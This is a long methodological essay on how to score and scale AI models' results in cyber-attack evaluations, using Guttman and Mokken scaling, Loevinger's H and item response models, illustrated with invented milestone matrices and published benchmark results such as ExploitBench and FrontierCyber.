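Reproducibility can be high simply because some items are very easy and others very hard, as in ExploitBench's published tier totals. Excluding Mythos Preview, eight models tried 41 flaws each, which makes 328 rows, with six columns for Tiers 5 to 2 and the two flags in Tier 1. Nearly every row has a 1 for reaching the flawed code, and almost none has a 1 in the last three columns. Guessing the more common result in each column therefore gets 1,770 of the 1,968 cells right, a minimal marginal reproducibility of 0.899.

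The fewest-changes count can never give a lower reproducibility than that, because the guessed row (a pass on Tier 5 and nothing else) is an orderly row. The tiers would therefore come within a thousandth of the 0.90 convention however the successes were spread across the rows. They may well form a good scale, but a reproducibility of 0.90 would not be evidence that they do.

Chance is a bigger problem in small matrices. Suppose the milestones were independent and every model passed A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. About 62% of rows would still be orderly. Ten such models would make four or fewer errors in total about one time in five, so the invented results above are weak evidence of a scale even though they meet both conventions. A hundred models would almost never reach a reproducibility of 0.90 by chance, but evaluators rarely have that many.

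Goodman (1959), in *Simple Statistical Methods for Scalogram Analysis*, developed tests of whether a coefficient of reproducibility differs significantly from what unrelated items would produce. A coefficient can easily exceed that baseline if some models are better than others at everything. Kenny and Rubin therefore proposed two measures of chance reproducibility. The first assumes independent items, and the second holds both the item totals and the respondents' totals fixed, which allows for strong and weak models. The second seems the better comparison for AI systems, because a matrix that includes both a small model and the best available one will almost always show some general difference in ability.

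Even a sound coefficient may leave the order of the milestones unsettled. In the example, A comes before B because eight models passed A and seven passed B. If B came first, Model 9's row would fit and Model 8's would not, Model 7 would still have two errors, and the total would still be four. The coefficient therefore supports the claim that the milestones form roughly one scale, but it gives no reason to put A before B.

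### The same models in an enforced chain

Now suppose the ten models attack the network from the beginning and can try each milestone only after passing the one before it. Model 7 passes A but fails B, so it never reaches C, which it could have passed, and its row changes from 1010 to 1000. Model 9 fails A, so it never reaches B, which it could have passed, and its row changes from 0100 to 0000. The other eight rows stay the same.

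Every row now fits the cumulative order, and reproducibility rises from 0.90 to 1 without any change in what the models can do. Scalability also rises to 1, so correcting for very easy and very hard items doesn't help.

The builders could just as well have arranged the milestones in reverse, with D first. Only Models 1 and 2 can pass D, so in that network they would achieve all four milestones and the other eight models would achieve none.

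| Set-up | Passes on A | Passes on B | Passes on C | Passes on D | Reproducibility | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint starts | 8 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Chain from A to D | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chain from D to A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The reversed chain, which runs from the hardest milestone to the easiest, also gets a perfect score, as would any of the 24 possible orders of the four milestones. A perfect pattern in an enforced chain is therefore no evidence of a difficulty scale.

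A significance test doesn't solve the problem. If the milestones in the chain from A to D were independent, with pass rates of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, all ten rows would be orderly less than 1% of the time. The test would correctly reject independence, because the network itself makes each milestone depend on the one before. The analyst could easily mistake that rejection for evidence of a common ability.

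Tutz (2019), in *On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models*, distinguishes a Guttman space from a Guttman scale, which this test conflates. A *Guttman space* is the set of rows in which no 1 comes after a 0. A *Guttman scale* also requires the thresholds to be in order, so that each item takes at least as much ability as the one before it. A strict chain forces every run into the Guttman space, whether or not the thresholds rise along the chain. With 32 milestones, it permits only 33 of the more than four billion possible rows.

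Tutz uses the problem √(9.0/0.3 − 5) to show the difference. A student has to divide, subtract and then take the square root, in that order, so every student's row consists of ones followed by zeros. But subtracting 5 from 30 is surely easier than dividing 9.0 by 0.3. Models for sequential steps allow for this by giving each step its own difficulty, so later steps don't have to be harder.

Discarding data can also produce a perfect pattern. In a construction that Tutz takes from earlier work by Andrich, the pass/fail results start out independent, and the analyst discards every row in which a 1 follows a 0. The remaining rows all lie in the Guttman space, even if the thresholds are in the wrong order. An evaluator who excludes "anomalous" runs as probable logging errors may do the same by accident. Removing Models 7 and 9 from the example would give a reproducibility of 1.

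He and colleagues imposed the pattern deliberately. They wanted to find topics in online course forums that would form a Guttman scale, from easy topics that most students post about to hard ones that few do. They first assigned each student an ideal row based on the student's grade, so that a grade of 35 out of 100 meant posting on the first four of ten topics. They then penalised their algorithm for departing from those rows. Across three courses, reproducibility rose from 0.60 with the ordinary algorithm to nearly 1, while the fit to the forum text got 5% to 8% worse. The near-perfect score mainly confirms that the penalty worked, so the researchers asked subject experts to judge whether the topics were useful. An enforced chain imposes the pattern just as firmly, but its effect is easier to overlook.

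Some intelligence tests have a milder version of the problem. The Stanford-Binet and Kaufman tests stop after a certain number of wrong answers in a row, and examiners commonly score the unseen questions as wrong. *Effects of Discontinue Rules on Psychometric Properties of Test Scores* (von Davier, Cho and Pan, 2019) notes that several earlier studies found ability estimates to be most biased under this scoring. Because these tests present their questions in order of increasing difficulty, there is some reason to expect that a person who keeps failing would fail the later ones too. There is no such reason to expect this in a strict attack chain, which ends the attempt after a single unsolved step.

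Leaving unattempted milestones blank would not fix the test, because there would be no errors to count. A Guttman error requires a failure and a later success in the same row, and a strict chain can't produce that combination.

### Designs in which the order can fail

The test is informative only if a model can pass a later milestone without passing an earlier one. Checkpoint starts are the most direct way to allow this, because they let every model try every milestone. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them to estimate the chance of finishing a task, and the same runs could supply a matrix for Guttman scaling.

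The disadvantage is that this method needs many runs. Ten attempts at each of the 32 steps of The Last Ones would take 320 runs per model, although each could be short, since it only has to reach the next milestone. Starting only at the nine larger waypoints would take 90 runs. The evaluator also has to decide how much to tell the model of what it would have learned in earlier steps. Giving the model only a password in some runs and a full set of notes in others would show how much this matters.

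Evaluators can compare the difficulty of two milestones within ordinary runs if the milestones lie on parallel routes, where both become available at the same moment and neither depends on the other. A run can then achieve either one alone. Suppose twelve runs by different models achieve exactly one of the two, and in eleven of them it is the same one. If the milestones were equally hard, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. But a model may choose one route and use up its budget there, so that its zero on the other reflects that choice rather than the milestone's difficulty. Evaluators can check for this in the record of attempts, and make it less likely by setting a budget large enough for both routes.

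Milestones that a model can skip also make out-of-order rows possible, but these rows are harder to interpret. In a run with the row 1011, the model may have failed the second milestone and found a way around it, or it may never have needed it. Counting an unneeded milestone as a Guttman error would treat an efficient attack as a sign of missing ability. Evaluators can often tell from the transcript whether the model tried the milestone, and they can test whether it could have succeeded by starting a separate run from a checkpoint. They also have to switch off automatic credit of the kind ExploitBench gives.

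Most real scenarios fall between a strict chain and full freedom. It helps to list all the pairs of milestones and mark the free ones, in which neither milestone is a prerequisite for the other. If A is required for B and B for C, while D is open from the start, three of the six pairs (A and B, A and C, B and C) have a forced order, and the three pairs that include D are free. A strict chain of 32 steps has 496 pairs, none of them free. Publishing the number of free pairs next to the coefficient would show readers how many pairs could have contradicted the scale.

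### Criticisms of the method and replies to them

An evaluator can easily produce a scale by dropping the items that don't fit. An encyclopedia entry, *Guttman Scale*, describes changing, dropping or adding items until the total score reproduces over 90% of the responses. In the ten-model example, removing milestone B leaves every row for A, C and D in order and raises the reproducibility to 1. But the evaluator would lose the most interesting result, that one model failed B and passed C while another passed B and failed A. That result is useful if B stands for a particular kind of defence.

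Guttman rejected the practice of dropping items that don't fit a scale. In a paper on misuses of statistics, published in Spanish as *Malos usos en estadística* (1979), he argued that researchers construct items, but whether those items form a scale is an empirical hypothesis about a given population. He compared throwing out items that don't fit a single dimension to rejecting evidence that the world is round. He also thought that items in the social sciences usually have several dimensions, and he preferred methods that allow for more than one. His argument supports testing whether items form a scale, but it doesn't defend the many published scales that were built by dropping items first. For attack milestones, it means choosing the list before seeing the results and reporting the coefficient for the whole list.

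Another criticism is that reproducibility depends on which people, or in this case models, are tested. Linacre (2000), in *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data*, simulated data from a Rasch model, in which the chance of passing an item depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. The spread of abilities and difficulties affected the expected reproducibility, but the length of the test and the number of people made essentially no difference. Reaching 0.90 required people with a wide range of abilities. The same milestones could therefore reach 0.90 when the models range from small to very capable, but fall short when an evaluator compares five leading models of similar ability.

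Another problem with the coefficient of scalability is that it has several definitions. The formula above gives 0.67 for the ten models. Menzel's 1953 version calculates the largest possible number of errors from the item totals and again from the respondents' totals, then uses the smaller figure. Here the two figures are 12 and 10, so the coefficient is 1 − 4/10 = 0.60. Menzel suggested a minimum between 0.60 and 0.65, so the milestones only just reach the bottom of his range. Others divide by the number of errors expected by chance, which is the approach behind Loevinger's H in Mokken scaling. With errors counted as in the table, the expected number is about 7.6 and the coefficient falls to 0.48. Linacre concluded that, from the standpoint of Rasch measurement, these coefficients are of little use for judging data quality.

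The most basic objection is that a perfect scale doesn't allow for chance. Suppose a model passes each of four milestones half the time. Only 5 of the 16 possible rows are orderly, so a single attempt at each milestone would produce a disorderly row 69% of the time, even though the milestones are equally hard for that model. Guttman knew that real data would not fit a perfect scale, but his coefficients count an error from an unlucky run the same as one from a model that consistently fails B and passes C.

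Linacre defended the core of the method by giving it a probabilistic basis. He argued that ranking people by their totals assumes that the total contains all the information in the data about ability. Only the Rasch model satisfies that assumption, so Guttman's scale becomes a Rasch scale once the ambiguity in counting is removed. This is a good reason to prefer the total-score rule, but it doesn't show that any particular set of milestones satisfies the assumption. An analyst can adopt the rule for convenience even when the total leaves out something important, such as which kind of defence stopped the AI model.

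Running the model several times from each checkpoint helps to distinguish bad luck from a real reversal. If Model 7 fails B in nine runs out of ten and passes C in eight, the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. If it passes both about half the time, its original 1010 row was probably noise.

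## Testing the order with Mokken scaling

In 1971 the Dutch political scientist Rob Mokken published a method that keeps Guttman's idea of a cumulative scale but allows for chance. Under this method, a model with more ability is more likely, but not certain, to pass each milestone. This suits AI models, whose results vary from one run to the next, but the method requires many more test-takers than most evaluations of attack capability have.

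### From a fixed rule to a rising curve

On a perfect Guttman scale, a model always passes a milestone if its ability is above the milestone's threshold and always fails if it is below. Mokken replaced the threshold with a curve that gives the chance of passing at every level of ability θ. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing milestone A, 70% for B, 40% for C and 10% for D. The difficulty order is clear, but about a quarter of the model's rows would still break it by chance. Mokken's approach allows for some rows like these.

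*A tutorial on how to do a Mokken scale analysis* (Sijtsma and van der Ark, 2017) sets out the assumptions of Mokken's two statistical models, one stricter than the other. The weaker one, *monotone homogeneity*, assumes that a single ability θ lies behind all the items, that the items are locally independent, and that the chance of passing each item never falls as θ rises. The curve relating θ to that chance can otherwise have any shape. If these assumptions hold, an evaluator can rank AI models by the number of milestones they passed, because a higher total indicates a higher θ on average, but the totals don't show how far apart two AI models are.

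The stricter assumption, *double monotonicity*, adds that the curves never cross. The milestones then keep the same order of difficulty at every level of ability, apart from ties, a property called *invariant item ordering*. An evaluator can therefore rank the milestones by their pass rates and apply that ranking to weak and strong models alike. A higher total can be read cumulatively only under this assumption, as a sign that the model probably passed what a weaker model passed and some harder milestones as well.

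Strict attack chains violate local independence, which Mokken scaling assumes. *Development of an international scale of socio-economic position based on household assets* used the method to rank households by their possessions, assuming that owning one item doesn't affect the chance of owning another at a given level of wealth. A strict attack chain also gets an automatic perfect score in a Mokken analysis, as it does from Guttman's coefficients. Using the method on attack chains therefore requires results from checkpoint starts or from separate tasks.

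Whether a single ability is enough is more debatable. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, suggest that one may be enough for language models, because all of them learn mainly by predicting internet text. But models differ in their later training, and developers may put very different amounts of effort into hacking skills. Differences in more than one ability might explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.5 at one tier of ExploitBench and trailed it at others.

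### Loevinger's H

The main statistic in a Mokken analysis comes from the psychologist Jane Loevinger, who introduced it in the 1940s. Take two milestones and call the one that more models passed the easier. A model makes an error if it passes the harder milestone and fails the easier one. If results on the two were unrelated, the expected number of errors among N models would be

E = N × (1 − p₁) × p₂,

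where p₁ is the share of models that passed the easier milestone and p₂ the share that passed the harder one. Loevinger's coefficient compares the observed number of errors, O, with this figure:

H = 1 − O / E.

H is 1 if there are no errors and 0 if there are as many as chance would produce. A negative value contradicts monotone homogeneity. The table shows the formula applied to the ten invented models that tried milestones A to D from checkpoint starts.

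| Pair | Errors observed | Errors expected | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1.4 | 0.29 |
| A and C | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| A and D | 0 | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| B and C | 1 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| B and D | 0 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| C and D | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| All pairs | 2 | 5.9 | 0.66 |

The value for the whole scale comes from totalling each column before dividing, so H = 1 − 2/5.9 = 0.66. The value for a single milestone uses only the pairs that include it, which gives 0.64 for A, 0.43 for B, 0.71 for C and 1.00 for D. B has the lowest value because both errors involve it. D's perfect score is limited evidence that it fits the order, since chance would have produced only two errors in its three pairs.

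By convention, items with an H below 0.3 do not form a scale. A scale is weak if H is between 0.3 and 0.4, medium between 0.4 and 0.5, and strong from 0.5 upwards. With an H of 0.66, the four milestones would form a strong scale. These benchmarks apply only to coefficients that count errors in pairs, not to those that count wrongly predicted cells.

### Ten models are too few

If the ten models were a random sample from a larger population, the standard error of H would be about 0.22. An approximate 95% interval would run from a little over 0.2 to the maximum of 1, which covers everything from "not a scale" to "perfect". Even this approximation is crude with so few models. For comparison, Sijtsma and van der Ark analysed seven questions answered by 541 people and found an H of 0.52 with a standard error of 0.02. They still called the scale medium because they couldn't rule out a true value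 below 0.5.

Like reproducibility, H depends heavily on which models the evaluator includes. Models 1 and 2 passed every milestone and Model 10 passed none, so none of the three contributed an error. Removing them leaves two errors among the other seven models but lowers the expected number from 5.9 to 2.0, so H drops from a strong 0.66 to 0.

Running each model many times adds no new models to the sample, but it can make the estimate of H look more precise than it is. Suppose the evaluator runs each of the ten models ten times and, in the extreme case, each model produces the same row every time. H stays at 0.66, but software that treats the hundred rows as a hundred test-takers will shrink the standard error to about 0.07. The interval then runs from 0.53 to 0.79, entirely within the "strong" range.

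Repeated runs of one model share the same ability θ if its settings stay fixed. Under local independence, they then differ only by chance, and the expected H among them is about 0 even if the milestones form an excellent scale. Pooling runs from different models therefore mixes differences in ability with chance differences. A low pooled H might mean that the milestones don't form a scale, or that most of the runs came from models of similar ability.

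Repeated runs are still useful for estimating how often each model passes each milestone. To keep the individual runs as rows in the data, an analyst can treat them as clustered within models, as pupils are clustered within schools. Koopman, Zijlstra and Van der Ark (2022), in *A two-step, test-guided Mokken scale analysis, for nonclustered and clustered data*, developed a version of Mokken's procedure for such data and demonstrated it on a quality-of-life questionnaire in schools. Their method can prevent false precision, but a hundred runs of ten models still contain only ten clusters, and fewer of these may be independent if several models are successive versions from one developer.

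### Selecting milestones automatically

Much of the method's popularity comes from its automated item selection procedure, which sorts a pool of items into one or more scales. It starts with the pair that has the highest H, then adds one item at a time, choosing the item that gives the highest H for the growing scale. A new item must have a positive H with every item already chosen and an overall H of at least some cut-off c, usually 0.3. When no remaining item qualifies, the procedure tries to build a second scale from what is left, and it labels any items still left over unscalable.

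If it used only the H values, the procedure would put all four invented milestones on one scale at the usual cut-off, and would leave out B with c at 0.45. But the usual software also requires the starting pair to have a statistically significant association, and none of the six pairs does. Even A and C, which have no errors, would show none by chance 22% of the time. Applied strictly to these ten models, the procedure would select no milestones.

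Sijtsma and van der Ark recommend running the procedure twelve times, raising the cut-off c from 0 to 0.55 in steps of 0.05. As the cut-off rises, a single scale should shrink gradually if the items reflect one ability and split if they reflect several. Their example is a 14-item personality questionnaire, half of it about negative feelings and half about shyness in company. At every cut-off up to 0.30, the procedure put 13 of the 14 items on one scale. At 0.40, it separated the two halves exactly as the questionnaire's designer had intended.

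An evaluator who accepted the default of 0.3 would have missed the split. The same could happen with attack milestones, for instance if one group mostly tests the ability to exploit software and another the ability to keep track of a large network. Two models might then have equal totals and opposite strengths. Item selection also makes it easy to drop inconvenient milestones, a practice Guttman objected to. It works better for finding milestones that need a second look than for deleting them.

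To check whether the curves rise, which item selection doesn't test, the analyst groups the models by their *rest score*, their total on all the other milestones, and checks that the pass rate never falls as the rest score increases. For milestone B, the pass rates are 50%, 67%, 67% and 100% as the rest score goes from 0 to 3. These are in order, but each group contains only two or three models, so one different result could put them out of order. Van der Ark and Koopman's *Conducts Mokken Scale Analysis* documents a free package for the R programming language that performs both item selection and checks of this kind.

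### A strong scale with no common order

H measures how well the items separate weak test-takers from strong ones. Items whose response curves cross can do this just as well as items whose curves don't, so a high H doesn't prove that the items have the same difficulty order for everyone, though it is often mistaken for proof. In an invented example, a hundred models attempt two milestones, P and Q, both available from the start.

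| Group | Passed P | Passed Q |
|---|---|---|
| 50 weaker models | 10 | 0 |
| 50 stronger models | 45 | 50 |
| All 100 models | 55 | 50 |

P is the easier milestone overall. The only errors come from five stronger models that passed Q and failed P, compared with 22.5 expected by chance, so H is 0.78. Both pass rates rise with ability, but Q was easier than P for the stronger models. P might be a tedious search that capable models sometimes abandon, and Q a technical step that weak models can't do at all. An evaluator who relied on the overall order would conclude from a strong model's failure at P that it couldn't have managed Q.

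This also happens with real data. *Construction of a questionnaire based on the Health Action Process Approach* reports on questions for Dutch parents about brushing their children's teeth. For 27 items, H was 0.45 and the curves showed no significant falls, which supports ranking the parents by their totals. But the items had no common order. Researchers often don't check for this. Sijtsma and van der Ark reviewed 91 recent papers that used Mokken scaling and found that 97% reported H or a related coefficient, but only 22% reported on invariant item ordering.

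To test the order, the analyst takes each pair of milestones and groups the models by their totals on the remaining milestones. If the milestone that is harder overall has the higher pass rate in some group, and the difference is too large to be luck, the order is not the same for all models. In the ten-model example, the test of A and B has three groups. A, the easier milestone, has the higher pass rate in one group, and the pass rates are equal in the other two, so no group reverses the order.

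The coefficient Hᵀ summarises how consistently the models order the whole set of milestones. It uses the formula for H with the rows and columns swapped (T stands for "transposed"). For every pair of models, the analyst counts the milestones that the weaker one passed and the stronger one failed. The ten models produce 4 such errors against 11.5 expected, so Hᵀ = 1 − 4/11.5 = 0.65. Analysts commonly apply the same benchmarks of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 to Hᵀ, which would make this ordering very consistent. Most of that consistency comes from the large differences between D and the other milestones, and Hᵀ provides little evidence about whether A is easier than B.

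Hᵀ should therefore come after the pairwise checks. In the personality questionnaire, only 4 of the 14 items showed no sign of violating a common order, and Sijtsma and van der Ark didn't calculate Hᵀ. *The Slovak Revised Dyadic Adjustment Scale*, a study of a questionnaire for couples, reports an Hᵀ of 0.31 and some violations, and argues that violations are common in psychology and don't prevent use of the scale. That is reasonable if the aim is to rank couples by their total scores, but it wouldn't be if an evaluator wants to say which attack steps come next in difficulty.

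### When difficulty labels and results disagree

Designers of attack tests often label the tasks by difficulty, and a model's results can contradict the labels. In Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, models attack real phones, databases and other systems. Each challenge is separate, so a model that fails one can still try the others. Irregular tested two OpenAI models on the same 226 challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

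| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Sol's success rate barely differed across the first three difficulty labels, and rose slightly from Easy to Hard.

If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, noise alone could explain why Astra scored higher on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Even if all 226 challenges were in those two bands, split to make the standard error as small as possible, the gap of nine percentage points would be only about 1.4 times its standard error. The real bands must be smaller, so the gap is even less significant. Sol also scored higher on Hard than on Medium, but it faced the same challenges, so its result is not independent confirmation. Astra's higher success rate on Easy challenges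 is probably real, because its lead of 24 points over Hard would be more than twice its standard error with as few as 40 challenges in each band.

Mislabelling is also plausible, because the labels are forecasts. In *FrontierCyber*, Irregular predicts the difficulty of each challenge before any model attempts it, using features such as the programming language, how closely experts have examined the code, and the strength of the defences. For phones and other devices, it scores the closest comparable software and multiplies the result by factors for the point of access, the objective and the device's settings. A mistake in one factor could put a whole family of challenges in the wrong band. Irregular acknowledges that any single prediction may be wrong and recommends judging capability across the whole suite.

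The mix of tasks could produce the same pattern even with sensible labels. Suppose models are unusually good at finding flaws in file parsers, and the Hard band has more parser challenges than the Medium band. Hard would then look easier overall, even if the labels were in the right order within each type of task. Comparing the bands separately for phones, databases and parsers would help distinguish this from mislabelling, if there were enough challenges of each type.

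The labels also raise the question of whether difficulty is the same for every solver. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE*, which describes an earlier scoring framework, aims for a difficulty score that depends only on the challenge. Using such a score to rank challenges for every solver assumes invariant item ordering. Sol did no better on Easy challenges than on Hard ones, while Astra did much better on Easy ones. This doesn't prove that the curves cross, because double monotonicity allows them to touch and Sol's three-point difference could easily be chance. Two models are too few to test the assumption, which would require results on each challenge from many models across a range of abilities.

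Those results would have to come from the same period. Irregular warns that difficulty drifts as vendors fix some flaws and details of other flaws become public, and it advises against comparing a June run of one model with a September run of another. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (about 10%) in an earlier version of the suite. Sol solved 15% in the later comparison with Astra. Combining both sets of results in one response matrix would make a change in the test look like a change in the model.

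### Nobody seems to have tried it on attack milestones

No published study appears to have applied Mokken scaling to attack milestones. In the closest work, Hardy and colleagues used Loevinger's H as one of several existing methods for finding faulty questions in AI benchmarks, such as those with a wrong answer key. They analysed mathematics and general-knowledge tests, whose questions don't depend on one another. Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026) also used Mokken scaling, in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*, but they applied it to 386 people's answers to questions about their reliance on language models.

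Hardy and colleagues propose a replacement for H that measures how much of the variation in one item a rising function of another can explain. They report that it finds faulty questions at least as well as the established methods. It is less suitable for testing a cumulative order because, for positively associated items scored 0 or 1, it equals the squared correlation, which is low whenever two items differ greatly in difficulty. In the ten-model example, A and D are in perfect order and have an H of 1, but their value on the new measure would be 0.06.

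*Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (BB Arena, updated November 2026) may already provide suitable data. It covers 31 model configurations on 100 simulated web targets. Each target has four rungs that a model must climb in order, so comparing rungs within a target would produce a meaningless H of 1. An analyst could instead treat each target as a single item scored from 0 to 4, since Mokken's method also handles items with several ordered scores. That would give 4,950 pairs of targets with no enforced order between them, and would test whether the targets share a scale, but not whether the rungs get harder.

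Thirty-one configurations are few, and some are close relatives, such as Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7. The best configuration solved only 22 of the 100 targets, so the top rungs probably have too few successes to be informative. A first analysis should therefore be exploratory, which is how *Mokken scale Analysis* (Wind, 2017) presents the method to educational testers. It could identify targets where weaker models outperform stronger ones, and evaluators could then recheck those transcripts. It could not establish a difficulty order precise enough to place two similar models on it.

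## Choosing a statistical model for steps taken in sequence

Mokken scaling can rank AI models, but it can't show how far apart they are. Item response theory can, because it specifies the exact curve that relates ability to the chance of passing. The choice of curve often makes little difference on an ordinary exam, but it matters more for an attack chain, where many runs never reach the later steps. One popular statistical model for partly completed tasks doesn't describe successive steps, although its inventor presented it as if it did.

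### The Rasch and two-parameter models

In the simplest version, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, the chance that a test-taker of ability θ passes an item of difficulty δ is

P = exp(θ − δ) / (1 + exp(θ − δ)).

If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance of passing is 50%. It rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher, and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower. The formula is simpler in log-odds, where log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − δ, so each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by about 2.7. On the government scale for Kimi K3, 400 points multiplied the odds by ten, which is equivalent to about 2.3 of these units.

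The Rasch model predicts that if one AI model's ability is two units higher than another's, its log-odds of success will also be two units higher on every item, easy or hard.

The two-parameter model relaxes this by giving each item a discrimination, a, which sets how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability:

P = exp(a(θ − δ)) / (1 + exp(a(θ − δ))).

An item with low discrimination, a, barely separates strong test-takers from weak ones. A test-taker one unit above the item's difficulty passes 88% of the time if a is 2, but only 62% if a is 0.5.

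Real benchmarks seem to need a separate discrimination parameter for each item. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted item response models to 192 language models' answers on eight benchmarks, which mostly test whether a model refuses harmful requests or answers truthfully. Within every benchmark, the steepest items discriminated roughly ten times as well as the flattest, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight. Adding parameters for lucky guesses and careless slips barely improved the fit further. A single underlying ability explained only 47% of the variation between models across the benchmarks, while three explained 77%. Refusing requests differs from breaking into networks, but these results are a reason not to assume that a single score will adequately describe dangerous capabilities.

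### Why a 32-step chain is not 32 items

Like Mokken scaling, both models assume local independence, meaning that passing one item doesn't change the chance of passing another once ability is fixed. A strict chain violates this assumption, because a run that fails step 17 can't pass step 18, whatever its ability.

Treating steps taken in sequence as independent makes results look more precise than they are. Suppose an AI model always completes the first 16 steps of a 32-step chain, passes step 17 half the time, and always finishes if it passes that step. Each run then ends with either 16 or 32 steps completed, depending only on step 17, and the standard deviation is 8. Software that treats the steps as separate items would model steps 17 to 32 as 16 independent coin tosses, which gives a standard deviation of only 2. After ten runs, the standard error of the average is 2.5 steps, but the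 software would report 0.6.

Exam statisticians usually look for this problem with Q3, a statistic Wendy Yen proposed in 1984. The analyst fits a model, subtracts each predicted chance of passing from the actual result (1 or 0), and correlates the remainders for each pair of items. If the model accounts for everything the items have in common, the correlations should be close to zero, though usually slightly negative because the ability estimates come from the same answers. Analysts often investigate pairs with a Q3 above about 0.2. In the 32-step example, any two steps from 17 onwards would have a Q3 of 1.

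For a strict chain, Q3 only confirms a dependence the builders already know about. It is more useful for milestones on parallel routes, which may be linked in ways nobody planned. For example, two of them might both become easy once a run finds a particular document. But with only ten models, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.33, so a cut-off of 0.2 means little. Leaving unattempted steps blank also disables the check for neighbouring steps in a chain, because every run that tried the later step had passed the earlier one, so the earlier result never varies and can't reveal dependence.

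A common remedy is to group related items into a *testlet* and analyse the group as one unit. *Some Considerations on the Partial Credit Model* (Verhelst and Verstralen, 2008) showed how much this can simplify the model. A full description of how 16 flags might depend on one another needs 65,535 parameters, but if the analyst keeps only the number of flags achieved, a model with 16 parameters can account for all of that dependence. The testlets must still be independent of one another once ability is fixed, which is more plausible for separate flaws or networks than for steps within one network.

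The counts alone can also reveal dependence. Verhelst and Verstralen use an inequality of Isaac Newton's that, for two independent milestones and runs of equal ability, becomes

(share achieving exactly one)² ≥ 4 × (share achieving neither) × (share achieving both).

If two milestones are independent, the square of the share of runs that achieve exactly one must be at least four times the product of the shares that achieve neither and both. Suppose 45% of one model's runs achieve neither milestone, 10% achieve one and 45% achieve both. The square is 0.01 and four times the product is 0.81, so the milestones can't be independent. An outsider could apply this test to published counts without seeing which milestones each run achieved.

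Another kind of testlet model keeps the separate items and adds a term γ for how well a particular run happens to go in a particular scenario:

log(P / (1 − P)) = θ + γ − δ.

A run that chooses a good approach early gets a positive γ, which raises its chances on every milestone. This is a sensible way to represent shared luck, but the model still gives every run some chance of success at every step, including steps the run couldn't try.

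Counting the milestones doesn't fully solve the problem for a chain either. It assumes that each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of ending on any count, rather than the count just below it, by 2.7. In a chain of Rasch steps, a stronger model is more likely to pass step 1 but also less likely to stop there, so each extra unit multiplies the odds of ending on 1 rather than 0 by less than 2.7. A strict chain needs a statistical model in which failing a step ends the attempt.

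### Three ways to model how far a run got

Three families of statistical models handle results with ordered levels. *Polytomous IRT Models I* (2025), a teaching module, explains each through its step function, the yes-or-no comparison from which the rest of the model follows. Let Y be the last milestone a run achieved, and let F be the Rasch curve, so that F(θ − δ) is the chance of passing an item of difficulty δ.

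| Family | Formula for milestone r | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Graded response (Samejima, 1969) | P(Y ≥ r) = F(θ − δᵣ) | Runs that got at least this far, out of all runs |
| Sequential, or step (Molenaar, 1983; Tutz, 1990) | P(Y ≥ r, given Y ≥ r − 1) = F(θ − δᵣ) | Runs that got at least this far, out of those that achieved the previous milestone |
| Partial credit (Masters, 1982) | P(Y = r, given Y = r − 1 or r) = F(θ − δᵣ) | Runs that stopped exactly here, out of those that stopped here or one milestone earlier |

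The formulas look alike, but they can lead to very different interpretations of the same results. Suppose 100 students of equal ability attempt √(9.0/0.3 − 5), the problem Masters used to introduce his model. Of these, 40 can't do the division, 10 stop after it, 20 stop after the subtraction and 30 also find the square root.

| Step | Graded response | Sequential | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
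| Division | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Subtraction | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 60 (83%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Square root | 30 of 100 (30%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |

Only the sequential column shows how many of the students who tried each step succeeded. Subtraction is the easiest step in that column, as one would expect. The graded column can only fall from one row to the next. Sixty students managed division, but the partial credit column makes it look very hard because it leaves out the 50 who went on to pass later steps.

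### How the partial credit model was misread

Masters explained his model as a series of steps. He wrote that the difficulty of the third step governs how likely someone who has reached level 2 is to complete that step. Ivo Molenaar objected the following year that the parameters don't have this meaning.

The mistake is easy to make because the formula contains a Rasch model for moving from level r − 1 to level r. But that model applies only to people who finish on one of those two levels. Someone who passes both the third and fourth steps finishes at level 4 or higher, so they are excluded from the comparison between levels 2 and 3 even though they passed the third step.

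Verhelst and Verstralen demonstrated the consequences with two imagined versions of a problem. Both start with an addition and a division, but the third step is a square root in one version and, in the other, an integral that almost no 15-year-old could solve.

| Result, for students of one ability | Square root | Integral |
|---|---|---|
| No steps completed | 10% | 10% |
| Stopped after step 1 | 45% | 45% |
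| Stopped after step 2 | 15% | 45% |
| Completed all three | 30% | Almost 0% |
| Step 2 pass rate among those who tried it | 50% | 50% |
| Partial credit comparison for step 2 | 25% | 50% |

Step 2 is identical in both versions, and half of the students who try it succeed. But the partial credit model estimates it to be about 1.1 units easier when a hard integral follows it. In a cyber range, if the builders strengthened only the defence at milestone 3, the same error would make milestone 2 appear easier.

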